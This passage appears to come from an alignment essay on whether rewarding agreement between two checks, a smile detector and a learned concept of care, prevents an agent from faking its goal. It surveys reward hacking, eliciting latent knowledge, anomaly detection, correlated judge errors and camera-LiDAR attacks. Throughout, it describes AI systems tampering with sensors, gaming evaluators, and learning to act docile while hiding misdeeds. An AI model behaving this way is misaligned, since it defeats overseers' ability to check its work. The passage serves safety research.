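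Good behaviour is also weak evidence of which kind of agent a designer has. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models on small tasks with a visible reward and a hidden safety goal. The models earned high rewards while doing worse on the hidden goal, and some of their apparently safe behaviour came from misunderstanding the task. Training didn't reliably help, because the models were competent enough to settle on a rewarding strategy before they discovered the safe one. The only reason a household agent doesn't hire the visitor might likewise be that it hasn't thought of it.

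A designer who wants value-child still needs to decide which evenings to reward during training, and she may well use the two checks to do it. Each staged evening that both checks accepted would then train the agent to value staged evenings a little more, even though it wasn't searching for the checks' mistakes. Work by Shang and colleagues suggests that this danger is smaller if the agent rarely stages an evening to begin with.

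## The view that the cause of the agreement must be checked

A designer who rewards evenings that pass both checks would like to know why they passed, because two very different evenings can. In one, the housemate cares about the agent. Her fondness makes her smile, which satisfies the cue check, and stay up late mending the agent's arm, which satisfies the concept check. In the other, the agent has hired the visitor with the coached smile and the invented history.

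If the housemate stopped caring, she would probably smile less and do fewer favours, and both checks would soon reject. But the visitor's performance doesn't depend on her feelings, so the checks would keep accepting for as long as the agent paid. On this view, agreement is worth something only when the thing the designer values produces it. Scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share, so the designer has to look at how the verdicts came about.

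### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group. Their toy example is a diamond in a vault with cameras and other sensors. An AI model learns to predict what the sensors will show after any sequence of actions, and a planner picks a sequence whose predicted readings look good. That sequence may keep the diamond safe, or it may let a thief take it while the cameras show a picture of a diamond. To predict that picture, the model may have to represent the fact that someone will tamper with the cameras. It then contains information that would change the designer's mind about the plan, but the predicted readings don't show it. The problem is how to train the model to report that information.

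The obvious method is to ask the model whether the diamond is still there and reward it for answering as a person would. But the model could learn either of two policies, which *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarises. A "direct translator" reports what the model itself represents, and a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence. Asked about the hired visitor, the direct translator would answer that she doesn't care about the agent, and the human simulator would answer that she does, because the designer would think so.

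Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains why better training answers don't fix this. The simulator matches the answers better than the honest policy does if people made mistakes in them, and the two match equally well if people made none, so training doesn't favor the honest policy in either case.

Another response is to add sensors, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. This may make tampering harder, but a capable planner can include the new sensor in its plan. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Mark Xu imagined an AI that kills everyone and hacks all the heartbeat sensors and cameras so that they keep showing healthy, happy people. The delusion box, which rewrites everything an agent observes, is the extreme case. A discussion in *some hacky elk ideas* points out that readings after tampering can be identical to accurate ones, and that people lack the predictor's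 information about which warning signs to look for.

Christiano and colleagues also considered a series of richer training sets and argued that none solved the problem. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as mapping an AI's model of the world onto a human's. The household agent might represent its housemate through thousands of patterns, none of which corresponds neatly to "she cares about me".

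The danger also depends on how hard it is to tamper, as it does for the household planner. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that if tampering with sensors is easier than achieving the goal, developers may inadvertently build powerful systems that find creative ways to tamper.

### Checking for the usual reason

In 2022, Christiano proposed looking for the reason behind the sensors' agreement. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the method:

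1. Collect situations in which the sensors show a safe diamond and the designer is confident that it really was safe.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's internal workings, for why it predicts those readings.
3. When the model predicts the same readings in a new situation, test whether the explanation still applies.
4. If it doesn't, treat the situation as suspect, even though the readings look perfect.

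Suppose the usual explanation for the picture staying the same is that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture still stays the same, but the explanation fails because the arrangement wasn't stable. Christiano argues that it would fail even if the fake were a perfect atom-for-atom replica.

A simpler example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A "glider" is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. In the training cases, two distant sensors fire 200 steps apart because one glider passes both. In a new case, two separate gliders might set off the sensors 200 steps apart, producing the same readings from a different cause.

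The household designer could take her trusted cases from the agent's first weeks, before it could use a telephone or spend money. She might still miss some staging, so let ε be the largest share of the trusted agreement that she thinks bad causes could explain. Any set of causes that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the agreement could then be the complete set of good ones. The method flags a new evening if at least one of these sets fails to explain that evening's agreement.

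Suppose both checks accepted on the trusted evenings for these reasons, and that she sets ε at 2%:

| Why both checks accepted | Share of trusted agreement | Share explained without it | Flagged in future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affection over dinner | 70% | 30% | No |
| Affection while watching a film | 27.5% | 72.5% | No |
| An affectionate phone call | 1.5% | 98.5% | Yes |
| Staging that the designer missed | 1% | 99% | Yes |

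The method flags the staging without anyone labelling it, though it also flags the phone calls, which are honest but rare. Lowering ε to 1.2% would clear the phone calls and still flag the staging, but lowering it below 1% would clear the staging too.

The causes separate neatly in the table, but Christiano doesn't expect them to in real models. When he wrote the proposal, his group didn't yet have an adequate definition of "explanation". He thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would be impossible, though he was optimistic about the overall approach.

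### A benchmark for tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, ran early experiments on this problem. They built four sets of text examples, each with several imperfect measurements of one fact:

| Task | The fact | The measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a short program leaves a "Diamond" object in a list | Printed shine, hardness and contents |
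| Generated stories | Whether a fictional AI really makes its profit target | What an auditor learns from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition | Three features of an edited version of the text |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Its results on test cases |

In one example, a thief's code replaces a diamond with an equally hard rock. Other code has already rigged the shine and contents readings, so all three measurements indicate a diamond.

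The training data for each task had a trusted part with no tampering and a larger part where the measurements could be wrong. For the diamond task, the trusted part had 5,000 examples and the larger part had 20,000. In the larger part, 10% of the examples were fakes that passed every measurement, and the detectors were trained without labels identifying them.

One method used examples where tampering had only half worked, so the measurements conflicted. The team first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity, to tell these examples from trusted ones. They hoped that successful tampering would look similar to half-worked tampering inside the model. The household designer could likewise train a detector on evenings when a visitor smiled but forgot her story.

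The team scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random real case above a random fake one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the diamond task, this probe scored 0.93 with one small model. A second probe, which looked for cases unlike the trusted ones, scored 0.91. On the stories, the first probe did best but was still far from perfect. On function correctness, no new method beat the simple baselines.

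Roger and colleagues weren't sure whether the methods or the data caused the failures. In the function task, measurements often conflict because a program with an honest mistake can pass some tests and fail others, so conflict is weak evidence of tampering. The household has the same problem, since the two checks also conflict over the exhausted housemate.

The team also used fixed examples, so no agent was trying to get past the detectors. A score of 0.93 on such examples doesn't measure how much effort a planner would need to find a fake that the detector misses.

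### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Later work has produced some excellent detectors for particular tasks but no reliable general one. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt named someone like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named someone like "Bob". The detectors learned from easy "Alice" questions and then had to pick out "Bob" answers to hard questions.

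EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes strong results from an earlier version of this test. But in that version, a detector could succeed by checking whether the prompt contained the name "Alice". When Johnston and colleagues used many different names, most tasks became harder.

Scores on the new test varied widely. The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic. On judging whether a text was positive or negative, the average score was about 0.5 with both language models tested, and the best was about 0.75. On questions about city populations, the average was 0.91 with one model and 0.49 with the other.

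Adding detectors didn't necessarily help. Detectors that used the model's internal activity in different ways mostly drew the same distinctions, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some of their scores. A second family, based on how much each part of the model affected the answer, was more independent, but simply combining the two families didn't improve detection.

Other researchers try to extract what a model believes to be true instead of flagging unusual causes. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, 2026) tested such methods without giving them correct answers for the task itself. When they asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, most methods picked up political leaning, which was more prominent in the model. No method was reliable across their tests, and combining several predictors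 helped only partly. A designer looking for "she cares about me" in the household agent could similarly find "she is cheerful" instead.

Results for truth probes are mixed. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that existing probes give neither accurate labels nor reliable confidence about a model's own knowledge. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes generalise reasonably well from limited supervision.

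Harris and colleagues instead describe in each training prompt how easily the evaluator is fooled. After training, they tell the model that its evaluator can't be fooled at all. In one experiment, a small model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right, and the reward often favoured agreeing with wrong answers. After ordinary training, the model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers. With correct descriptions of the evaluator, this fell to 21.6% on average, but the habit persisted in three of nine runs. Honest disagreement had also earned more reward with the stricter evaluators used in training, so the model had to extend a pattern it had already seen rewarded. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence that a model would report a fact that every training evaluator had missed.

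### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes reaches a similar view from the design of reward functions. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions or the state of the world. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he argues that such a function can't penalize lying without penalizing getting caught lying, because the penalty arrives only when something detects the lie. The two penalties are therefore the same, although only the first sounds sensible.

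He expects the agent to learn the second lesson. Each time it breaks a rule unnoticed and gets what it wants, training strengthens the habit. He argues in *Reward Function Design* that this eventually produces an AI that acts docile while it looks for chances to do serious harm. Similarly, if a household designer penalised the agent whenever she found a receipt for a hired visitor, it might learn to hide the payments by using cash.

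The alternative is a reward that also depends on what the agent is thinking. Even when nobody detects a lie, the liar's internal state may differ from an honest speaker's. Byrnes thinks human social drives work this way, through crude access to the brain's own learned patterns. For example, someone who realises that a puzzling remark an hour ago was a compliment feels pleased at once, although nothing visible has changed.

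In his spider example, a person whose fear depended only on seeing the spider would learn to end it by closing their eyes. Closing them doesn't help, because the brain also reacts to the thought that a spider is nearby.

By this definition, the agreement rule is already partly a form of thought-reading, because the concept check applies to the agent's own picture of the situation, which may include the visitor's fee. As long as the agent keeps the fee in that picture, the designer can detect some staging that no camera would show.

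### Honest novelty

New situations also produce agreement in new ways. If the diamond was safe in every trusted case because nobody tried to rob the vault, then it is safe for a new reason when a thief comes and the AI stops him with a clever defence. The method may flag that defence just as it flags tampering. The household agent would have the same problem if it won its housemate's affection by mending her bicycle for the first time.

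Christiano considers this more serious than flagging rare but familiar causes. He replies that an AI could still do impressive things without using a new mechanism, and that for some purposes a false alarm only means that people take a closer look. His main reply is to use both sensors to find what they have in common. The paths to the camera and the pressure plate both run through "the diamond is safe" when nobody comes and when the AI stops the thief, but not when the thief tampers with each sensor. So the method could accept a new cause as long as it works through the same shared event.

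This gives the household designer another reason to have two checks. A pleasant dinner and a mended bicycle both act on the housemate's fondness, which produces the smile and the favours. A recorded voice and a set of selective memories are connected only by the agent's plan to use them. The hired visitor is harder to classify, because her smile and her story both come from one friendly person in the room. If the method describes the shared cause on trusted evenings as a friendly person in the room, she fits that description. To exclude her, the method would need a narrower one, such as affection that doesn't depend on payment.

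Even a perfect version would accept a housemate's attachment if the agent had cut her off from her other friends, because her affection would be sincere. In 2022, Christiano's group had mostly set the two-sensor idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

### A third check with its own errors

A detector of causes is one more check, so Turner's argument that checks joined by "and" form a single evaluator applies to it too. It may still be worth having. In the earlier example of random sampling with shared errors, about 80% of acceptances were false. If a detector rejected 95% of those false acceptances and 10% of the true ones, the false share would fall to about 18%.

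The agent's plan depends on which mistakes the detector makes. As before, the hired visitor takes 3.5 hours and the separate tricks take 5. Suppose that mending the bicycle takes 4 hours and a familiar way of winning affection takes 6. Without the detector, the agent hires the visitor. If the detector catches her but misses the separate tricks, the agent mends the bicycle. But if the detector also wrongly flags mending the bicycle as abnormal, the agent cheats with the separate tricks, because they take less time than the familiar way of winning affection, which is the only honest option left.

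False alarms do less harm if the designer uses the detector only to choose training data. She can leave out the evening with the bicycle and lose little more than one example. Roger and colleagues think it plausible that discarding a fixed share of the most suspicious cases would be enough in practice. They also warn that a detector may add little protection if its rare failures coincide with the AI's most dangerous actions.

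## Do the two checks make the same mistakes?

The agreement rule protects a designer less if the cue check and the concept check are often wrong about the same situation. Its defenders expect this to be rare, because a fixed detector of smiles and a learned concept of care work differently. Critics expect a capable planner to find whatever mistakes the two share. Most measurements of shared mistakes come from panels of AI judges, which probably resemble each other more than a cue and a concept do, but the same mathematics applies in both cases.

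### Shared and private errors

Suppose two judges score each evening for how much the housemate cares, and each score is the true value plus an error. The two errors are *c* + *u*₁ and *c* + *u*₂. The shared part, *c*, changes both scores by the same amount, as a paid visitor's charm might. The other parts, *u*₁ and *u*₂, each change only one score, as a badly placed lamp might affect only the judge that looks at faces.

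Averaging the scores tends to cancel the private parts but leaves all of *c*. Afrin and Shihab start from a standard formula for this. If each of *J* judges has an error with variance σ², and the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ²(1/*J* + (*J* − 1)ρ/*J*).

With two judges and ρ = 0, the variance is 0.5σ², half that of a single judge. If ρ = 0.8, it is 0.9σ², so two judges reduce the variance only as much as about 1.1 independent judges would. Adding more judges with the same correlation hardly helps, because the variance never falls below 0.8σ².

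Two checks can agree nearly all the time and still be unreliable, because disagreement comes only from the private parts of their errors. If ρ rises from 0 to 0.8 while σ² stays the same, the expected disagreement between two judges (their average squared distance from the mean score) falls from 0.5σ² to 0.1σ², even though their average becomes less accurate.

Search makes a shared error more costly, because the optimizer's curse favours situations that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. If *v* is the variance of the average error, the chance that one candidate's error exceeds *t* is then at most exp(−*t*²/2*v*), and the chance that any of *K* candidates does so is at most *K* times that. Apart from errors that affect all candidates equally, the winner's score therefore exceeds its true value by at most

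√(2*v* log *K*)

on average. The winner also falls short of the best available candidate by at most twice this amount on average.

With σ = 1 and 100 candidates, the limit on overstatement is 3.0 for one judge, 2.1 for two independent judges, and 2.9 for two judges whose errors correlate at 0.8. The limit would rise back to 3.0 if the planner searched 10,000 candidates with the independent pair, or about 170 with the correlated pair.

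But these limits may not hold for the household planner. The proof requires the errors to average zero over the candidates the planner considers, even after it has seen earlier scores. A planner that has learned that both checks overrate charming visitors will propose charming visitors, and the errors in their scores average well above zero.

### Why scores alone can't reveal a shared error

Suppose both checks give the visitor's evening 8 out of 10. The designer can't tell from these scores whether she cares about the agent and the evening is worth 8, or she came for the money and it is worth 2, in which case both checks overstate it by 6.

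Afrin and Shihab's proof generalises this. For any set of adjustments that average zero across situations, we can add each adjustment to the true value of its situation and subtract it from every judge's error there. The scores, and therefore the disagreements between judges, stay the same, but the shared error changes. No analysis of the scores can therefore recover the shared error without further assumptions. The designer needs an anchor, which is Afrin and Shihab's term for outside information about the true value.

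If the designer subtracts the same anchor, a noisy estimate of the true value, from both scores, its noise enters both differences and looks exactly like a shared error. The remedy is to use two anchors. For each evening, she subtracts each anchor separately from the average score and multiplies the two differences. Once she has removed any constant offsets, she averages these products over many evenings. The anchors' noise cancels out, leaving the variance of the checks' own error.

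This works only if the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the checks' errors. The designer might use two anchors, a private interview with the housemate and a record of whether she comes to help when the agent breaks down. But a housemate who smiles out of politeness may also be too polite to admit her dislike in the interview, which would then share the cue check's error.

In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, a single noisy anchor gave an estimate of 1.626, while two anchors gave 0.623. Afrin and Shihab have confirmed the two-anchor remedy only on synthetic data. When they tried a related guarantee on real school mathematics problems, they could use the exact answer as one anchor, but they had only 80 pairs of candidate answers. The allowance for sampling error was about 36 times the variance they were trying to measure, so the guarantee was useless. They estimate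 they would need about 100,000 pairs.

There are no known correct answers for judging care, so both anchors would be imperfect. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned judges from different model families as possible anchors. The judges' rankings correlated at 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Judging affection is probably closer to the open-ended case.

They also tested panels of judges on answers from two small language models. A panel of four judges from three model families was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. With 32 candidate answers, replacing one judge with this panel reduced how much the scores overstated the chosen answer's quality by 33% for one model and 46% for the other. But the gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best available one shrank by only 10% and 16%.

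These figures depend on a separate learned judge, which was used as the ground truth. Errors that only the judge makes would make the panel look less independent than it is, while any errors it shares with the panel would make the panel look more independent.

### From averaging to agreement

The agreement rule doesn't average its checks, but it has the same weakness. With graded scores, the nearest equivalent is to take the lower of the two. If *q* is the true value, the lower score is

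*q* + *c* + min(*u*₁, *u*₂),

which still contains all of *c*.

Suppose a visit needs a score of 6 to pass and is really worth 2. If a trick of the light adds 9 to the cue check's score alone, the scores are 11 and 2. The visit passes if the rule uses their average, 6.5, but fails if it uses the lower score. If the visitor's charm instead adds 6 to both scores, both are 8 and the visit passes under either rule.

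For pass-or-fail checks, correlation translates directly into joint mistakes. If each check wrongly accepts a share ε of false situations, and these errors have a correlation of ρ, both checks wrongly accept a share

ε² + ρε(1 − ε).

With ε at 5%, a correlation ρ of 0.8 gives a joint error rate of about 4%, as in the earlier example of random sampling with shared errors. If real care makes up 1% of situations, ρ has to be below about 0.16 for most accepted situations to involve real care.

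### Training against several judges

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early large experiment on this problem, using models that are small and old by current standards. The team trained reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. They pretrained models of three sizes on general text, five times per size with different random seeds. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model on preference data five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

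On ordinary test data, the models for any one task and size were about equally accurate. But when one of them chose the best of many answers, models that shared its first stage of training also tended to overrate that answer, while models with a different first stage rated it lower. Models whose random seeds differed only late in training therefore still shared many errors.

Panels of five reward models showed this when picking the best of many summaries. With the largest models, the pick beat ordinary output 90% of the time when the panel's members differed from the first stage of training, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% when a single model chose. A still larger reward model judged these comparisons.

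But some faults were common to every member, and training a language model against the panel amplified them:

- When the goal was helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly half.
- When the goal was good summaries, they doubled in length and copied much more of the original text.
- When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary has less in it that can be wrong.

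Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the outputs far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. They also tried using the lowest score on the panel, which is the rule closest to requiring agreement. It did slightly better than averaging on summaries when the reward models were smaller, but worse than the alternatives overall.

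Panels of reward models that differ only in their random seeds remain a common baseline. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trained four such models and combined them in three ways. Its single reward model, which merges several varied internal parts, generally led to better results than all three panels, as scored by a larger model trained on the same preferences.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, give a clearer example of shared error, because they could check the true answers. They trained a small language model on school mathematics by asking an evaluator, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the evaluator's probability of answering "Yes". At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the correct answers.

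With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model learned to repeat its final answer and to add empty reassurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Both habits seem to have exploited the evaluator's tendency to agree with whatever text it was given.

The researchers then used four evaluators, built on different language models, and averaged the logarithms of their scores. Accuracy still eventually collapsed, because the model found phrases that most of the evaluators scored highly.

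This reward is closer to an agreement rule than an ordinary average is, because averaging logarithms has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. One evaluator that is almost certain of "No" therefore lowers the reward sharply. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the ordinary average is about 0.75, but the reward corresponds to a probability of about 0.31. The result is evidence against the idea that combining similar judges more strictly is enough to keep them from being fooled. However, one of the four evaluators was the model being trained, so not all of them were fixed.

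Giving the evaluator some of the correct answers did help. Accuracy stayed stable when it saw the answers to 10% of the problems and fell slightly when it saw only 1%. Similarly, the household designer could investigate a few evenings thoroughly and give the concept check the results, if she had a reliable way to find out what the housemate felt.

### Unlike judges

Judges of different kinds can share far fewer errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two answers was better and compared their verdicts with trusted labels. Ten judges built from five small open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they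 would have by chance.

Between leading models and small open ones, however, the correlation was only 0.07. The following table applies these correlations to two pass-or-fail checks that each wrongly accept 5% of false situations, with real care again making up 1% of situations and always passing:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrongly accept | False share of what passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% of false situations | 20% |
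| 0.07 (a leading model and a small open one) | 0.6% | 37% |
| 0.56 (leading models from different companies) | 2.9% | 74% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 80% |

If a smile detector and a learned concept differ at least as much as a small open model and a leading one, the rule could be quite useful against random sampling. But Hossain and colleagues found that a mixed panel of eleven judges, though equivalent to about 3.8 independent ones compared with 1.4 for the three leading models, had a majority vote that was right slightly less often (91.5% against 93.3%). The small models added their own mistakes, as the cue check does when it rejects an exhausted housemate.

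A correlation over all errors may also understate the danger. A designer worried about fakes needs to know how often both checks err when care is absent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that some pairs of models make more correlated errors on bad items than on good ones, especially when judging facts and truthfulness.

With a third check, such as the detector of causes from the previous section, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all three checks fail at once. Suppose two households each have four possible fakes. In the first, one fake fools all three checks, and each of the other three fools a different single check. In the second, three of the fakes each fool a different pair of checks, and the fourth fools none. In both households, every check accepts two of the four fakes and every pair of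 checks accepts one in common, but only the first household has a fake that fools all three checks.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general result and measures its effect on 67 language models. All 67 were wrong on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about two and a half times the share predicted by a standard statistical model fitted to their correlations. The estimate rests on only 17 such problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain. A designer with three checks should still count how many fakes fool all of them, because measuring the checks two at a time isn't enough.

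### Different builds and different evidence

A cue check and a concept check differ more in structure than two language models do. There is no obvious reason why a cartoon face that fools the cue check would also fool the concept check.

But judges that are built differently can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three reviewers who approve an action if at least two agree. When a fault corrupted evidence that all three used, they approved an unsafe action 97.3% of the time. Labelling the reviewers as different models lowered this only to 96.8%. Giving them separate sources of evidence lowered it to 6.7%, or to 0.1% when all three had to agree. The simulation was programmed to include the fault in the evidence, so it illustrates the point more than it tests it.

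With separate sources, the reviewers also disagreed more often after a fault, in 91% of cases instead of 26%. That disagreement would give a designer a visible warning.

The household agent's cue check uses the face and voice in front of it. The concept check could use different evidence, such as who paid for the visit or whether the housemate helps when nobody thanks her. If the concept check relies mainly on how warmly people speak and smile, a good performance fools both checks, even if they are built differently.

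### A concept trained by the cue

The two checks become more alike if the designer trains the concept check on the cue check's outputs, as Byrnes and Cannell think the brain does. She might want to do this because the cue check can label thousands of evenings with no extra work.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse what a learner inherits from an imperfect teacher. In the simplest version of their theory, the learner keeps the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Its average squared error is then

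*A* + (the inherited part of the teacher's squared error),

where *A* is the error that would remain even with perfect labels.

Suppose the cue check has an average squared error of 5, with 4 coming from paid smiles and 1 from odd patterns of light. If the concept check can represent paid smiles but not the patterns of light, it inherits the 4 and drops the 1. If paid smiles contributed 1 and the patterns of light 4, it would inherit only 1, although the cue check's total error would still be 5. So the designer can't tell from the cue check's accuracy how well it will train the concept check.

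A more capable concept check isn't necessarily a safer student. It can represent care better, which reduces *A*, but it can also represent more of the cue's mistakes. If it could reproduce every label exactly, it would inherit every error. The theory covers only squared error and learners whose outputs depend linearly on their labels. But *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises other theoretical work with a similar conclusion, that students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows the students to correct them.

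More unlabelled evenings wouldn't show the designer how good the student is. In one of Li and Cai's examples, a student's squared error is 1 higher than its teacher's in one possible world and 3 lower in another, but the two worlds look identical to the designer without true labels. As in Afrin and Shihab's proof, she needs some correct labels to tell them apart. If she is choosing how much to trust several teachers, the number of labels she needs grows with the number of teachers rather than with the complexity of the student.

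### When to stop training

The designer could try to stop training the concept on the cue's labels before it copies too many of the cue's errors. Byrnes discusses a similar choice in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), for an AI whose desires keep adjusting to fit its reward. If the adjustment continues, the desires come to fit the reward's mistakes too, which he calls over-sculpting, but if it stops, they may generalise badly to new situations (under-sculpting).

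For over-sculpting, suppose the cue check wrongly accepts 5% of false situations, and the concept check at first accepts only one in ten of those. Both then wrongly accept 0.5% of false situations. Now suppose that each round of training on the cue's labels halves the remaining difference between the two checks on these cases:

| Rounds of training | Cue's false accepts that the concept also accepts | Both wrongly accept |
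|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 55% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 78% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 89% | 4.4% |

In the random-sampling example, most accepted situations would already be fakes after one round. After three rounds, the second check would add very little. The same training would also teach the concept check to reject the exhausted housemate, because the cue check labels her silence as an absence of care.

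Stopping early helps only if the agent learns the right concept before the wrong one, which Byrnes doubts. He expects an AI to learn not to get caught misleading people before it learns not to mislead them, because people show annoyance when they catch someone. Likewise, the agent in the household would probably learn "she smiles at me" before "she cares about me."

Research on training strong models with weak labels offers a formal parallel. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, within its framework, a model trained only briefly on weak labels ends up with a mixture of its own bias and its teacher's. It doesn't reach the truth even with unlimited data.

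Stopping also leaves nothing to correct the concept. Suppose the housemate moves abroad and asks an AI assistant to write affectionate messages to the agent on her behalf. A person unsure whether this still counts as care could think it over and notice how each answer feels, which Byrnes describes as consulting their innate social reactions again. An agent with a frozen concept has no such reactions to consult. It might accept the messages because they are warm, or reject them because she didn't write them, depending on associations it learned before the question came up. Byrnes considers this the main danger of under-sculpting.

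A commenter on Byrnes's post is more hopeful, pointing out that language models already use intuitions from their training data to reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases. In the post, Byrnes responds to a similar objection by saying that such cases may not be truly unfamiliar, since the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

A designer could also take a middle course and let the concept learn only in some situations. Byrnes thinks human compassion works partly this way. Like the spider predictor, the brain's learned detector of other people updates only at certain times, in this case when a face, voice or touch shows that somebody is present. People therefore don't gradually unlearn their concern for absent friends.

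This would stop the household agent from retraining its concept through daydreams about a devoted housemate. A hired visitor could still retrain the concept, because her face and voice would trigger learning. A recorded voice might also trigger it.

The agent could also limit what it learns, as people do when they avoid addictive drugs. An agent that already had a good concept of care might avoid paid company to keep from learning to like it. But an agent with a bad concept might also avoid the experiences that would correct that concept.

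The designer can reduce this problem by training the concept check on data other than the cue's outputs, such as the few evenings she has investigated herself and what people have written about friendship and betrayal. Written accounts include hired flatterers and tired parents, whom a smile detector misjudges. But they also include many affectionate smiles, so the concept would probably still share some of the cue's errors.

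## How much does it cost to fool both at once?

Error correlations matter less to a planner than the effort of producing one situation that fools both checks. In the earlier example, a fake took 3.5 hours if one staged visitor fooled both checks, 5 if each check needed its own trick, and 7 if the tricks interfered with each other. Nobody seems to have measured this effort for a smile detector and a learned concept of care. The closest evidence comes from self-driving cars and birds.

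### One object against two sensors

Many self-driving cars combine a camera, which picks up colour and texture, with LiDAR, which uses laser pulses to measure distance and shape. Engineers widely regarded this combination as a general defence because they assumed an attacker couldn't fool both sensors at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption.

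Earlier attacks had targeted one sensor at a time. Stickers change how an object looks but hardly change its shape, so they have little effect on LiDAR. Lasers can fool LiDAR, but nobody had shown that they also fool the camera software. An attacker could use both methods together, but Cao and colleagues point out that the costs would add up and the two would have to be synchronised precisely. Because an object's shape affects both the camera image and the LiDAR signal, they instead had a computer search for small changes of shape that would hide an ordinary object from both.

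The team counted an attack as successful only if both sensors' software missed the object. A car that drives on only when neither sensor reports an obstacle is following an agreement rule for "the road is clear", and an altered object that both sensors miss causes a joint error under that rule. The team tested three kinds of object in 100 recorded driving scenes each, against several pairings of camera and LiDAR software. The altered traffic cones and benches escaped detection every time, and a child's toy car did so 91–97% of the time. In a driving simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

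The physical evidence is more limited. In a miniature test with a real camera and a real LiDAR, a printed cone went undetected by both sensors at 18 of 20 positions, while the software detected a normal cone at 19. The only full-size road test covered LiDAR alone.

A search with full knowledge of the software fooled both sensors nearly every time, although toy cars designed against one pairing also fooled the other pairings about 75% of the time. Random changes of about the same size fooled both sensors only 8% of the time, and a cruder search reached 9% with twice as many attempts. The household planner could become well informed too, since it learns the results of its own checks every evening.

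An agent that finds a way to fool both checks can reuse it. Suppose the household agent needs 20 hours to work out a visitor's script that fools both, and 1 hour to arrange each visit. The first fake evening takes 21 hours, but over 100 evenings the average is 1.2 hours, compared with 4 hours for an honest evening. A designer who compares the effort of one fake evening with that of one honest evening will therefore underestimate the risk.

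### Sensor fusion in 2025 and 2026

Later work has not shown that combining sensors reliably prevents attacks. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception. Only six attacked the stage that combines the sensors. Sixteen recommended combining sensors as a defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question. The review also describes an object that interferes with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time, so adding a third sensor doesn't necessarily prevent an attack that uses a single object.

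A false accept for the household agent is closer to a car detecting something that isn't there. Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated an attack that makes the camera and LiDAR agree on the same non-existent object. The attack uses a separate trick for each sensor, and the two false signals have to match in position. Khan inserted these signals directly into the data instead of building the equipment, so the simulation shows that agreement can be faked, but not how hard it is to coordinate two physical tricks, which the household designer would most like to know.

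A designer can make the signal harder to fool by requiring both checks to accept the same person at the same moment. Suppose the agent plays a recording of a warm voice while it thinks about an absent friend who really does care. The cue check accepts the voice and the concept check accepts the friend, but the trick fails because the checks haven't accepted the same person.

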